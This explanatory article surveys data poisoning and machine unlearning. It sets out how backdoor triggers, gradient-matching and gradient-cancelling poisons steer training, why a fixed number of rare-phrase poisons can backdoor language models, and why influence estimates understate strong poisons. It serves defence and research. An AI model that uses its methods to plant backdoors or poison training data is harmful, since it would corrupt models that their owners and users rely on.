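# Data poisoning and why strongly influential poisons are hard to unlearn in deep learning

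## Poisoned training data, unlearning, and what "amplitude" means

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model misbehaves. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures of computer worms. Attacks outside the laboratory are hard because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but a few have happened. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.

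Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data prompted most of the early work. Another natural use is removing the influence of poisoned data. Deleting the poisons from the dataset is easy, but it doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on them, so an unlearning method has to modify those parameters.

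### Training as an average over examples

A neural network computes its output from an input x and a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how far the output lies from the desired answer, the label y. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in many small steps. At step t the algorithm draws a small batch B of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss for each one, averages these gradients and moves the parameters a short way against the average:

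θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇θ ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the examples i in B

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the step. Each term ∇θ ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ) is a per-example gradient. The parameters would move in the direction of its negative if example i were alone in the batch.

A poison affects the model only through its own term in this sum, but plain SGD doesn't limit the size of that term. In a batch of 100, one gradient 99 times as long as each of the others can cancel all of them, even if they all point the same way. Clean gradients usually partly cancel one another, so in practice a much shorter poison gradient would be enough.

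The formula also shows why subtracting a poison's own gradients after training would not fully remove its effect, even with a complete record of them. SGD evaluates every gradient at the current parameters θₜ, which depend on all earlier steps. Once a poison has moved the parameters, the clean examples produce different gradients than they would have without it, and the record doesn't include those changes.

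### What poisoners aim at

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked with four kinds of poisoning, which differ in aim.

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. NIST classifies it as an "availability" attack and notes that owners can usually detect it by monitoring standard accuracy metrics. In the version that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, the attacker first chooses a bad set of parameters, then designs the poisons so that their gradients cancel the clean gradients there. This makes the average gradient close to zero, so SGD tends to stay at those parameters if it reaches them.

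Targeted poisoning changes a model's predictions on one or a few chosen test cases without changing its other predictions, so a poisoned model can pass every routine accuracy check.

Backdoor poisoning ties a wrong output to a trigger, a pattern the attacker can later put into any input. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image or a word in a text. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the word "Disney", which occurred in 355 of the 25,000 film reviews in their training data.

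Gaussian poisoning adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve, to some training inputs. The noise has no consistent pattern, so it barely reduces accuracy. But it affects the gradients, which leaves a faint correlation between the noise and the trained model. Anyone who kept a copy of the noise can measure that correlation before and after unlearning to see how much of the poisons' influence remains.

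Poisons also differ in their labels. A mislabelled poison has the wrong label, such as a picture of a cat labelled "chair". For a clean-label poison, the attacker changes only the input, and the label is the one a careful person would give it. Clean-label attacks suit settings where the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus engines assign the label. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisons to work.

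### The retrained model as the standard

The examples to be removed form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. Unlearning is judged against the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. Because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random, this standard is a distribution of models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the two usual definitions. Unlearning is exact if the updated model has the same distribution as a retrained one. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ, under a distance measure that the researcher must specify.

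A popular measure of unlearning comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped.

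Retraining meets the standard by construction, but it is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold. Retraining is sometimes impossible because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, the original training pipeline or the record of where the data came from may be gone. Approximate methods are worth having only if they take much less computation than retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed theirs up to 10% of the original training computation and considered that generous.

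It is tempting to judge unlearning by whether the model now fails on the deleted examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues give three cases that show why this does not work:

- If the forget set is an entire class of images, a retrained model should fail on it.
- If it is a random sample of clean images, a retrained model should do about as well on it as before, because it has learned from similar ones.
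- If it consists of images that the model got wrong to begin with, nobody can say in advance what a retrained model would do.

This test is even worse for poisons. A clean-label poison might be a slightly altered photograph of a truck, labelled "truck". A model that had never seen the photograph would very likely still recognise the truck. An unlearning method that makes the model fail on it has therefore moved the model away from the standard, and the model may still misclassify the test case the attacker chose. The damage from a poison appears on other inputs, so Yoon and colleagues want evaluators to measure the induced behaviour directly, for instance by checking how often a trigger still works.

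### Removing examples and removing a behaviour

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different goals. They call the first "untraining", which means undoing the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set. The standard for untraining is the retrained model described above. They reserve "unlearning" for a wider goal, in which the forget set is only a sample of some behaviour or concept, and the standard is a model that never saw any example of that behaviour or concept.

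Suppose 750 training images carry a trigger and the owner has found 100 of them. Perfect untraining yields the model that would have come from all the other data, including the 650 triggered images the owner missed, and that model very probably has the backdoor. Perfect unlearning, in the wider sense, yields a model trained on none of the 750, so the method must generalise from the found poisons to the missed ones. If the owner has found all 750, the two goals coincide, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, and untraining is enough.

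The distinction seems sound, but researchers have not agreed on the vocabulary. Yoon and colleagues also want to separate removing data from controlling behaviour, yet they would reserve the word "unlearning" for the goal that Triantafillou and colleagues rename. Most experiments on poisons follow the older usage, in which unlearning aims to match a model retrained without the forget set. The word has that meaning here unless a wider one is stated.

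### Four quantities behind one word

"Amplitude" has no agreed definition in research on poisoning. When the word appears, it usually describes the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses "backdoor trigger amplitude" for the amount added to a pixel's brightness, from 16 for a faint pattern to 255 for the standard one. *Active Poisoning* (2024), on attacks against brain-computer interfaces, uses it for the factor that scales a wave added to recorded brain signals. Neither usage measures how much the trained model changes. Here, amplitude means how strongly a poison affects training, which can be measured in at least four ways.

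The norm of the input change measures how much the altered input differs from the original. The figures can be hard to compare even within one study. Pawelczyk and colleagues, for example, capped the change to any single pixel value at 16 for targeted poisons, set no cap for indiscriminate ones, and drew Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.32 for images.

The norm of a poison's per-example gradient is the length of the term it adds to the gradient sum in an SGD step. This norm changes from step to step, so a reported value means little without the training step at which it was measured.

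In linear regression, the leverage of a training point is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the point determines the model's prediction at that point. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs, the leverage of point i is xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, which does not depend on the point's label. For deep networks, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) computes leverage from the inputs to the last layer, which is usually linear.

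The removal shift is the difference between the parameters trained with the poisons and those trained without them. It resembles an older statistic, leave-one-out influence, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines as the change in loss on a test case when one example is left out of training.

A small regression shows how much the four can differ. Ten clean points lie on the line y = 2x, at x = 1, 2, …, 10. The model is a line through the origin, fitted by least squares, so its only parameter is the slope. An attacker alters an eleventh point, originally (1, 2). The gradients are of half the squared error, evaluated at the fitted slope.

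| Altered point | Input change | Gradient norm | Leverage | Removal shift (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 12): only the label changed | 0 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| (100, 200): moved along the line | 99 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| (100, 2): moved, label kept | 99 | 734 | 0.96 | 1.91 |

Only the label of the point (1, 12) was changed, yet it has the largest gradient in its dataset, nearly four times the next largest. Removing it hardly moves the line. The point at (100, 200) is far from the others and has high leverage, but it agrees with them, so its gradient is zero and removing it doesn't move the line at all. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) connects the classical formula for deleting a point to modern influence estimates. One factor in that formula is the point's residual (its distance from the fitted line), which is zero here. The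 point at (100, 2) has the same leverage but pulls the slope from 2 down to 0.09.

Dorseuil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for privacy. In their linear model, the examples that an attacker can most easily identify as training data have high leverage and are fit poorly. On deep networks, their leverage-based score identified the most exposed examples better than loss or gradient norm did.

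A larger input change can even weaken a poison. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, varied the strength α of a trigger in the training data and kept the trigger at test time fixed. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The attack's success rose with α, peaked and then fell. For linear classifiers with a squared loss they prove that the learned weight on the trigger direction behaves approximately like

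h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

with positive constants A, B and C. This peaks at α = √(B/C) and then shrinks roughly as 1/α. With the logistic loss, which is more usual in classification, very strong triggers put the poisons so far on the "right" side of the boundary that their loss is almost flat and their gradients nearly vanish. The theorems cover simplified data, but the network showed the same rise and fall.

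Text has no pixels, so the first quantity has to be measured differently. One can count the words or tokens that the attacker changed, but swapping one word may leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it. One can also measure the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. Pawelczyk and colleagues added their Gaussian noise to these embeddings. That works for testing an unlearning method, but an attacker who can only submit text could not do it, because a noisy embedding generally matches no word.

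The removal shift is the most direct measure of what unlearning has to undo. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured it for logistic regression on image features, where the loss has a single minimum and the shift is therefore unambiguous. Both targeted and indiscriminate poisons shifted the parameters much further than random clean examples did. The measure is more meaningful for a whole set of poisons than for any one of them, because a backdoor created with 750 images would presumably survive the removal of one image almost unchanged. In a deep network, two training runs on identical data end at different parameters, so the difference between two models reflects chance as well as the poisons' effect. Computing the removal shift also requires the retraining that approximate unlearning is supposed to avoid.

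## How a few poisoned points come to dominate training

A few poisoned points can dominate training only if they contribute about as much to the summed gradient in the SGD steps as the clean points do. This can happen because the poison gradients are very large, or because they are ordinary in size but all point in the same direction. An attack can also combine the two.

### Size and alignment

Suppose a training set has 50,000 clean examples, each with a gradient of norm 1, and that these gradients point in unrelated directions. The squared length of their sum is

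‖Σ gᵢ‖² = Σ ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ gᵢ·gⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

If 50,000 clean examples have gradients of norm 1 that point in unrelated directions, the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared norms, which is 50,000, plus the inner products between different gradients. These inner products are positive about as often as negative, so they add up to roughly zero, and the sum has a length of about √50,000, or 224. If 250 poisons also have gradients of norm 1, but these all point in the same direction, their sum has a length of 250. The poisons are about half a per cent of the data, but their summed gradient is longer than that of all the clean examples.

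A single poison with a gradient of norm 250 would have the same effect as 250 poisons whose gradients have norm 1 and point in the same direction. But the single poison would stand out, and a cap on gradient norms would remove most of its influence while leaving the 250 smaller gradients unchanged.

Comparing total lengths understates the poisons' advantage in one way, because the clean sum is spread over all the dimensions of the parameter space. In a model with a million parameters, its component along any one fixed direction would typically be about 224/√1,000,000, or 0.22, so it does little to offset the poisons along their own direction.

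In another way, the comparison overstates the poisons' influence. Clean gradients are related, especially early in training, when they share a large component through which the model learns its task. If the average inner product between two clean gradients is only 0.001, the clean sum has a length of about 1,600, and the poisons have little influence on the model's next update. As the model fits the clean data, the shared component shrinks and the poisons' relative weight rises.

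In a single step, the poisons' effect is small compared with the noise from the clean data. A batch of 100 contains half a poison on average, which contributes a gradient of length 0.5, while the clean gradients add up to a random vector of length 10. Over the first pass through the data, the random part grows with the square root of the number of steps, but the poisons' part grows in proportion to the number of steps because their gradients are aligned. With these numbers, the two parts are equal after about 400 steps.

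### Poisons built for their direction

Gradient matching is a way to make alignment serve a targeted attack. Suppose the attacker wants the model to give a wrong label to one particular test image. The gradient of the loss for that image with the wrong label, g_target, shows which parameter changes would produce the mistake. The attacker slightly alters other training images, which keep their correct labels, so that their gradients point as nearly as possible in the direction of g_target. A training step against a poison gradient g_poison then changes the loss on the wrong answer by about

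−η · (g_target · g_poison)

This is negative whenever the angle between the two gradients is below 90 degrees, so each step that fits the poisons also makes the wrong answer more likely. No single poison needs to look unusual. The match is exact only at the parameters the attacker used to compute it, so the attack depends on the gradients staying aligned as the parameters change.

Gradient cancelling, the method behind the indiscriminate attack described earlier, starts from a destination, the bad parameters w. If φ is the poisons' share of the training set, the condition is

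(1 − φ) · (average clean gradient at w) + φ · (average poison gradient at w) = 0

If 1% of the training data is poisoned, the average poison gradient has to be 99 times as long as the average clean gradient and point the opposite way to cancel it. That may be easy near the parameters that clean training would find, where the average clean gradient is short, but it is harder at parameters that would ruin the model.

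*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows which model parameters an attacker can make training produce. For least-squares regression, any positive share of poisoned points is enough if the attacker can place them anywhere. For many classification losses, no choice of poisoned points works if their share is below a threshold.

Logistic loss shows where the threshold comes from. Take a linear classifier with parameters w, and let m be a point's margin, which is positive if w classifies the point correctly. The inner product of the point's gradient with w is −m/(1 + eᵐ). This grows without limit as the point is more badly misclassified, so a poison can pull very strongly towards a smaller w. Its pull towards a larger w is limited because the inner product never goes below −0.278, since a point that w already classifies confidently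 has almost no gradient. If the clean data pull towards a smaller w with an average inner product of 0.01, the attacker needs at least 3.5% poisons to hold w in place, and at least 26% if the average is 0.1.

Lu and colleagues also cite an earlier result that two distinct poison points are often enough to produce any reachable target parameters. But the attacker has to repeat those points many times, an extreme case of alignment, so the share of data that must be poisoned does not fall. Training also does not always end at a reachable target. With a convex loss, parameters with zero average gradient are a minimum, and gradient descent will find them. A deep network has many parameter settings with zero average gradient, and the starting point affects which one SGD approaches.

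*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compares data poisoning with an attack on distributed training, where each participant sends a gradient and a dishonest one can send any vector. A poisoner has less freedom, because most gradients match no image. A CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. To see how close real images could come to a malicious gradient, the researchers computed one at each training step, for instance one that would turn the average gradient against the clean one. They then searched for images whose gradients were closest to it.

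The poisons imitated malicious gradients well enough to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, even when they made up as little as 1% of the data. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first poisoning attack to make a neural network useless. They also report that it worked against a defence that discards gradients far from the others. Sending malicious gradients directly was still more effective overall.

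However, this attacker is unusually powerful because they know the model's current weights, hold data from the same distribution as the training set, and can make new poisons at every step. Somebody who plants files on the web and waits for a company to collect them has none of these advantages. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attacks using poisons prepared once, in advance, reduced neural networks' performance only slightly. Their experiment is better evidence of how much harm training data can do in principle than of the risk from an ordinary attacker.

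### Why a stronger trigger can do less harm

Backdoor poisons all contain the same trigger and carry the same wrong label, so their gradients share a component and align without elaborate design. However, strengthening the trigger beyond a certain point weakens the attack, and the linear model of Flynn and colleagues shows why.

In a simple special case of their model, a linear classifier is trained with squared loss to output −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classes are far apart, and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) is negligible. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to examples from the −1 class and relabels them +1. These poisons make up a small share φ of the training set. Clean inputs have a variance of 1 along the trigger's direction, so α is measured in standard deviations.

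Let h be the weight that the model learns along the trigger. A poison gets the output −1 + αh, which falls short of its label by 2 − αh. The poisons therefore push h up with a force of φα(2 − αh). But any weight along the trigger also turns the random variation of the data into errors, and these push h down with a force of h. Training settles where the two forces balance:

φα(2 − αh) = h, which gives h = 2φα / (1 + φα²)

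The strength α multiplies each poison's pull on the weight, but a higher α also means that a smaller weight is enough to fit the poisons, after which they stop pulling. The weight is largest at α = 1/√φ, which is 10 for a poison share φ of 1%.

| Training strength α | Learned weight h | Added to output by a trigger of strength α | Added to output by a trigger of strength 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
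| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

An input from the −1 class is assigned to the other class when the trigger adds more than 1 to the output. If the attacker can use the same strength at test time as in training, a stronger trigger always helps, as the third column shows. But the test trigger is often more constrained. Flynn and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a stop sign, whose size is limited in a way that edits to a training image are not. With a test trigger of strength 15, the attack works only if the training strength was between about 4 and 26.

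In this model, h is also the removal shift along the trigger, because training on clean data alone would give a weight of zero there. The last of the four rows has by far the largest input change and the smallest shift for unlearning to undo.

The gradients of logistic loss nearly vanish for such well-separated poisons. Flynn and colleagues prove that, with this loss, the weight along the trigger shrinks at least about as fast as (log α)/α for large α. They also prove that, with ample data, the whole parameter vector approaches the one that training would reach if the poisons' term were dropped from the loss. For example, at a strength of α = 10,000, a weight of 0.01 along the trigger already gives the poisons a margin of about 100. Their loss is then nearly zero, so the clean data determine the other parameters.

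Accuracy on clean data also rises with α. Poisons with a very weak trigger are hardly more than mislabelled examples, and the model can fit them only by getting similar clean examples wrong. A strong trigger lets it fit the poisons separately. An owner who monitors accuracy would therefore get less warning as the trigger becomes more visible.

The ResNet-18 experiment used about 9,600 training images in two classes, aeroplanes and cars. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner. Flynn and colleagues tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 and kept the test strength at 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy, averaged over 25 runs, rose with training strength, as in the linear model.

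In experiments that varied the trigger's pattern and kept both strengths at 0.5, triggers worked best along directions in which clean images vary little. The balance of forces explains this too. If the clean data have variance s² along the trigger, the downward force is s²h, and the highest weight the attacker can achieve is √φ/s. Along a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation, the highest weight is ten times as large and is reached at a tenth of the strength. The evidence from deep networks covers only one architecture and one pair of classes, but it agrees with the theory on each of these points.

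Weak triggers can still be dangerous. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) studied how strong a trigger has to be when there are few poisons and the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. In a linear model, the learned weight is at first proportional to φα, where φ is the fraction of training points that are poisoned and α is the trigger strength. A triggered input multiplies that weight by α again, so the attack's success depends on φα². An attacker with a hundredth as many poisons therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect.

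A neural network can also learn new features, and a feature may respond to the square of the trigger's strength. If φ is the share of poisoned points and α is the trigger's strength, the weight on such a feature is at first proportional to φα². A triggered input multiplies that by α², so the effect is proportional to φα⁴. With a hundredth as many poisons, an attacker then needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong for the same effect. Seddik and Seddik prove this for a single neuron with a quadratic response, assuming that its feature lines up with the trigger as well as possible. When they trained the feature too, it reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible overlap. They also compared networks with frozen and trainable features on synthetic data and three image datasets, and weaker triggers worked on the networks with trainable features at every poison share. Estimates based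 on linear models therefore probably understate how vulnerable deep networks are to small numbers of faint poisons.

### How the influence builds up during training

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give a general formula for the effect of a small share of poisons. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the clean loss, H the curvature of that loss at θ₀, and g the average poison gradient there. If the losses are smooth and the minimum is curved in every direction, the poisons move the minimum by approximately

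θ_φ − θ₀ ≈ −φ H⁻¹ g

The shift in the parameters depends on the number of poisons, the size and alignment of their gradients, and the curvature along their common direction. If the curvature is 0.01, a poison gradient moves the parameters 100 times as far as a gradient of the same size would where the curvature is 1. In least-squares regression, the curvature in a direction is essentially the variance of the data in that direction, which is another way to see why triggers work best where clean images vary little.

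The shift is proportional to the poison share φ, but the resulting increase in clean loss is proportional to φ², because the clean loss is flat at its minimum. Seddik and Seddik find that the clean accuracy of their backdoored neuron also changes in proportion to φ². Clean accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how far a small share of poisons has moved a model.

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran for long enough. Near a minimum, gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters along a direction of curvature c by

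φ · g_c · (1 − (1 − ηc)ᵗ) / c

after t steps, where g_c is the poison gradient's component in that direction. For small t this is about φ·g_c·ηt, whatever the curvature. What differs is when the growth stops. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the shift is practically complete after 50 steps, at φ·g_c. With a curvature of 0.001 it is 95 times as large as that after 1,000 steps and 632 times as large after 10,000, and it is still growing towards a limit of 1,000 times.

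Poisons can therefore keep gaining influence along flat directions long after the clean loss has stopped improving noticeably. Undoing the shift these poisons cause is just as slow. If the owner deletes them and continues training on the clean data, the shift shrinks by the factor (1 − ηc)ᵗ, so at a curvature of 0.001 more than a third of it would remain after 10,000 steps.

Halder and colleagues developed their theory to explain measurements on language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, then compared their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on clean text. The smooth theory predicts that perplexity rises with the square of the poison share, but in the experiments it rose with a non-integer power. They prove that a smooth loss with a well-curved minimum cannot generally produce such a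 power.

They suggest that this happens because language models have many nearly flat directions, and training stops before the poisons have had their full effect along the flattest ones. They present this as a modelling hypothesis and give some numerical evidence for it. In a model with 774 million parameters, both the fitted power and the overall scale of the damage changed systematically during training. These experiments used random corruption, in larger amounts than a typical backdoor attack. The results support the idea that the effect of poison depends on training time, but the experiments did not test whether backdoors strengthen as training goes on.

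### The number of poisons and their share

In the cases so far, the poisons' share of the data has determined their effect. For some attacks on language models, however, the share seems to hardly matter. In a large 2025 experiment that motivated Seddik and Seddik's work, Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of malicious documents could poison models of very different sizes. If the number is constant, an attacker doesn't need more documents to poison a larger training set, even though they make up a smaller share of it.

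The linear backdoor model suggests how this is possible. Suppose there are m poisons among n examples, and the clean data have variance s² along the trigger. The learned weight is then

h = 2mα / (ns² + mα²)

The size of the dataset appears only in the term ns², which represents the resistance of the clean data. Take 250 poisons with a trigger of strength 3, and let the dataset grow from 50,000 to 5 million examples:

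| Variance of clean data along the trigger | Trigger adds, with 50,000 examples | Trigger adds, with 5 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

In the first row, a hundred times more data makes the backdoor almost a hundred times weaker. In the second row, the backdoor still works because the extra examples hardly vary along the trigger and so have little effect on the weight. If the trigger is a phrase that never occurs in clean text, s is zero and n drops out of the formula, so even one poison would be enough in this model. In practice, regularisation and limited training time also limit the weight, which may be why real attacks need more than one.

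This reasoning implies that a constant number of poisons should not be enough when clean data contradict the poisoned behaviour. There is a hint of this in a comment on the LessWrong post *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, where a reader points out that the post's attack depends on the share of poisons. The reader's explanation is that the attack tries to change the model's behaviour broadly, so all the clean data counteract it, whereas Souly and colleagues used a rare trigger phrase that the clean data did not contain. This explanation fits the algebra, but it is a conjecture without a controlled comparison to support it.

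Feature learning probably helps the poisons too. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, if the number of poisons stays the same while the dataset grows a hundredfold, the trigger must be 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times for a linear model. But the theory still requires a stronger trigger as the dataset grows, so the lack of opposition from clean data seems to better explain why the number of poisons needed stays nearly constant.

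This also makes such a backdoor hard to remove. The model's owner can't dilute it by collecting more clean text, and further training on text without the trigger produces little or no gradient that would reduce the weight the poisons created.

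## Why influence estimates miss the strongest poisons

The influence function is the usual way to estimate how far a poison moved a model's parameters without retraining the model. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. The estimate uses the poison's gradient and the curvature of the loss, both calculated at the trained model's parameters. It is good for weak poisons but can be far too small for strong ones, and beyond a certain strength it shrinks as the poison gets stronger.

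### A small change, extrapolated

Give the poison p an adjustable weight w in the training loss. At w = 1 it counts like any other example, and at w = 0 it is gone. Let θ(w) be the parameters that minimise the loss for a given w. At the minimum the gradients cancel:

Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ(w)) + w · ∇ℓₚ(θ(w)) = 0, summed over the clean examples i

A slight change in w upsets this balance, and the parameters move until it is restored. Differentiating at w = 1 gives the rate of that movement:

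dθ/dw = −H⁻¹ gₚ

Here gₚ is the poison's gradient at the trained parameters, and H is the curvature of the whole training loss, including the poison's own term. As in the previous section's formula for a small share of poisons, multiplying by H⁻¹ converts a gradient into a movement. Removing the poison changes w by −1. If the rate stayed constant all the way, the parameters would move by

θ(0) − θ(1) ≈ H⁻¹ gₚ

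This is the influence estimate. The inner product of this movement with the gradient of a test case's loss predicts the effect on that test case. For a large network, H is too big to invert, so Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹ times the test case's gradient using products of H with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. The inner product of the result with any training example's gradient then predicts how removing that example would affect the test case.

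Influence estimates can be wrong because they assume the parameters change at a constant rate as the poison's weight is reduced. The poison contributes to the Hessian H, so reducing its weight also reduces the curvature it adds. If the poison supplied most of the curvature in some direction, removing the last bit of its weight moves the parameters much further than removing the first.

### The exact error in least squares

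In linear regression the error has a simple formula. Take half the squared error as the loss, and let r be the poison's residual at the trained parameters. Its gradient is then −xₚr, its curvature is xₚxₚᵀ, and H is XᵀX. Let δ be the true movement caused by removal. After removal the clean gradients must cancel among themselves, which requires

(H − xₚxₚᵀ) δ = −xₚ r

Moving the second term to the right and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives

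δ = −H⁻¹xₚ (r − xₚᵀδ)

The bracket is the residual that the poison would have under the clean model. To find it, multiply both sides by xₚᵀ and write h for the leverage xₚᵀH⁻¹xₚ. The result is r − xₚᵀδ = r / (1 − h), and therefore

δ = −H⁻¹xₚ r / (1 − h) = influence estimate / (1 − h)

The influence estimate is 1% too low for a poison with a leverage of 0.01, and too low by a factor of 100 for one with a leverage of 0.99. A high-leverage poison pulls the fit so close to itself that only a small part of its original residual remains, and the influence function calculates its estimate from that small part.

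*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that influence functions can misrank training points even in linear models, where many researchers have treated them as accurate. In its small regression example, the influence function ranks one point first, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most.

### One poison at four strengths

Suppose 100 clean points have x = 1 or x = −1 and y = x, and one poison has x = A and y = −A. The model is y = βx, so training on the clean points alone gives a slope of 1. The clean points contribute 100 to the total curvature and the poison contributes A², for a total of 100 + A².

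| A | Fitted slope | Leverage | Poison's gradient | Total curvature | Influence estimate | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 101 | 0.0196 | 0.0198 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 30 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 180 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 100 | −0.98 | 0.99 | 198 | 10,100 | 0.0196 | 1.98 |

The strongest poison gets the same estimate as the weakest, although it moved the slope 100 times as far. In this example, the true shift is 2h and the estimate is 2h(1 − h), which never exceeds 0.5. The curvature keeps growing with A², but the gradient levels off just below 200 because the slope cannot fall below −1.

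Lowering the weight of the A = 100 poison step by step shows where the extrapolation goes wrong. Halving the weight moves the slope only from −0.98 to −0.96, and at a tenth of the original weight the slope is still −0.82. Removing the last hundredth of the weight moves the slope from 0 to 1, half of the total shift.

If the owner tries to unlearn this poison by adding the influence estimate to the slope, 99% of the shift remains. Repeating the step with fresh gradients but the same curvature removes about 1% of the remaining shift each time, so halving it takes about 70 steps.

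Within any one of these four datasets, the estimate still ranks the poison first, because it is 100 times as large for the poison as for any clean point. But the size of the estimate is unreliable, and so is any comparison between poisons of different strength. This matters for work that uses the size as a score. *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, by Pan, Ying and colleagues, measures how hard an example is to unlearn by the length of H⁻¹g, without the leverage correction. By that measure, the poisons with A = 1 and A = 100 are equally hard to unlearn.

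A small input can also have high leverage. Suppose a poison carries a trigger of size 1 that no clean point contains, and the model has a separate weight for it. Only a small penalty, with a curvature of 0.01, constrains this weight. If the rest of the model's output is held fixed and falls 2 short of the poison's label, training sets the trigger's weight to 1.98. The leverage is again 0.99, and the influence estimate is 0.0196. Leverage depends on how much curvature the clean data and the penalty supply along the poison's direction.

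Koh and Liang's attack experiment shows how an image can gain leverage without looking unusual. They trained only the last layer of a large pretrained image network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. For each test image they targeted, they altered one training image imperceptibly, which flipped the prediction for 57% of the targets. The pixel changes were under 1% of the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class, but in the network's features the changes were about as large as the corresponding distance, and they went in a direction in which the other images vary little. The attack did not depend on the estimated size of the influence being right, because it used influence functions only to choose which way to change the image and retrained the model after every change.

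### Taking the poison's curvature out

The remedy in the regression example is to divide the same gradient by the clean curvature, 100, instead of the total. This gives 0.0198, 1.0, 1.8 and 1.98, the exact shifts. In general the step is

(H − Hₚ)⁻¹ gₚ

where Hₚ is the poison's own curvature. This is one step of Newton's method on the clean loss, starting from the poisoned model. It is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, because the curvature is then the same everywhere. Koh and Liang's derivation passes through an expression that still contains the removed point's curvature. They then drop that term, which is legitimate for an infinitesimal change of weight but not for the removal of a high-leverage point.

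Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the Newton step was very accurate for logistic regression on most of their datasets, even where influence estimates were far off. But it takes a lot of computation, because each new set of points to remove needs its own matrix inversion.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a cheaper compromise. They compute the Newton step for each point separately and add the results. In linear and logistic regression this requires no extra inversion, because each point's step is just its influence estimate divided by 1 − h. For logistic regression the leverage is

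h = ŷ(1 − ŷ) · xᵀH⁻¹x

where ŷ is the predicted probability for that point. The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) is there because a confidently classified point has little curvature.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on image, text and audio data. They converted each example into features with a fixed method, usually a pretrained network, and fitted a logistic regression on the features. They then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points and retrained. The rescaled estimates were close to the true effects in almost every case, while the ordinary ones were usually too low. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, the ordinary estimates also ranked the removed sets in the wrong order. The two methods agreed when there were many more examples than features, or when regularisation was strong, because a single point then has little leverage.

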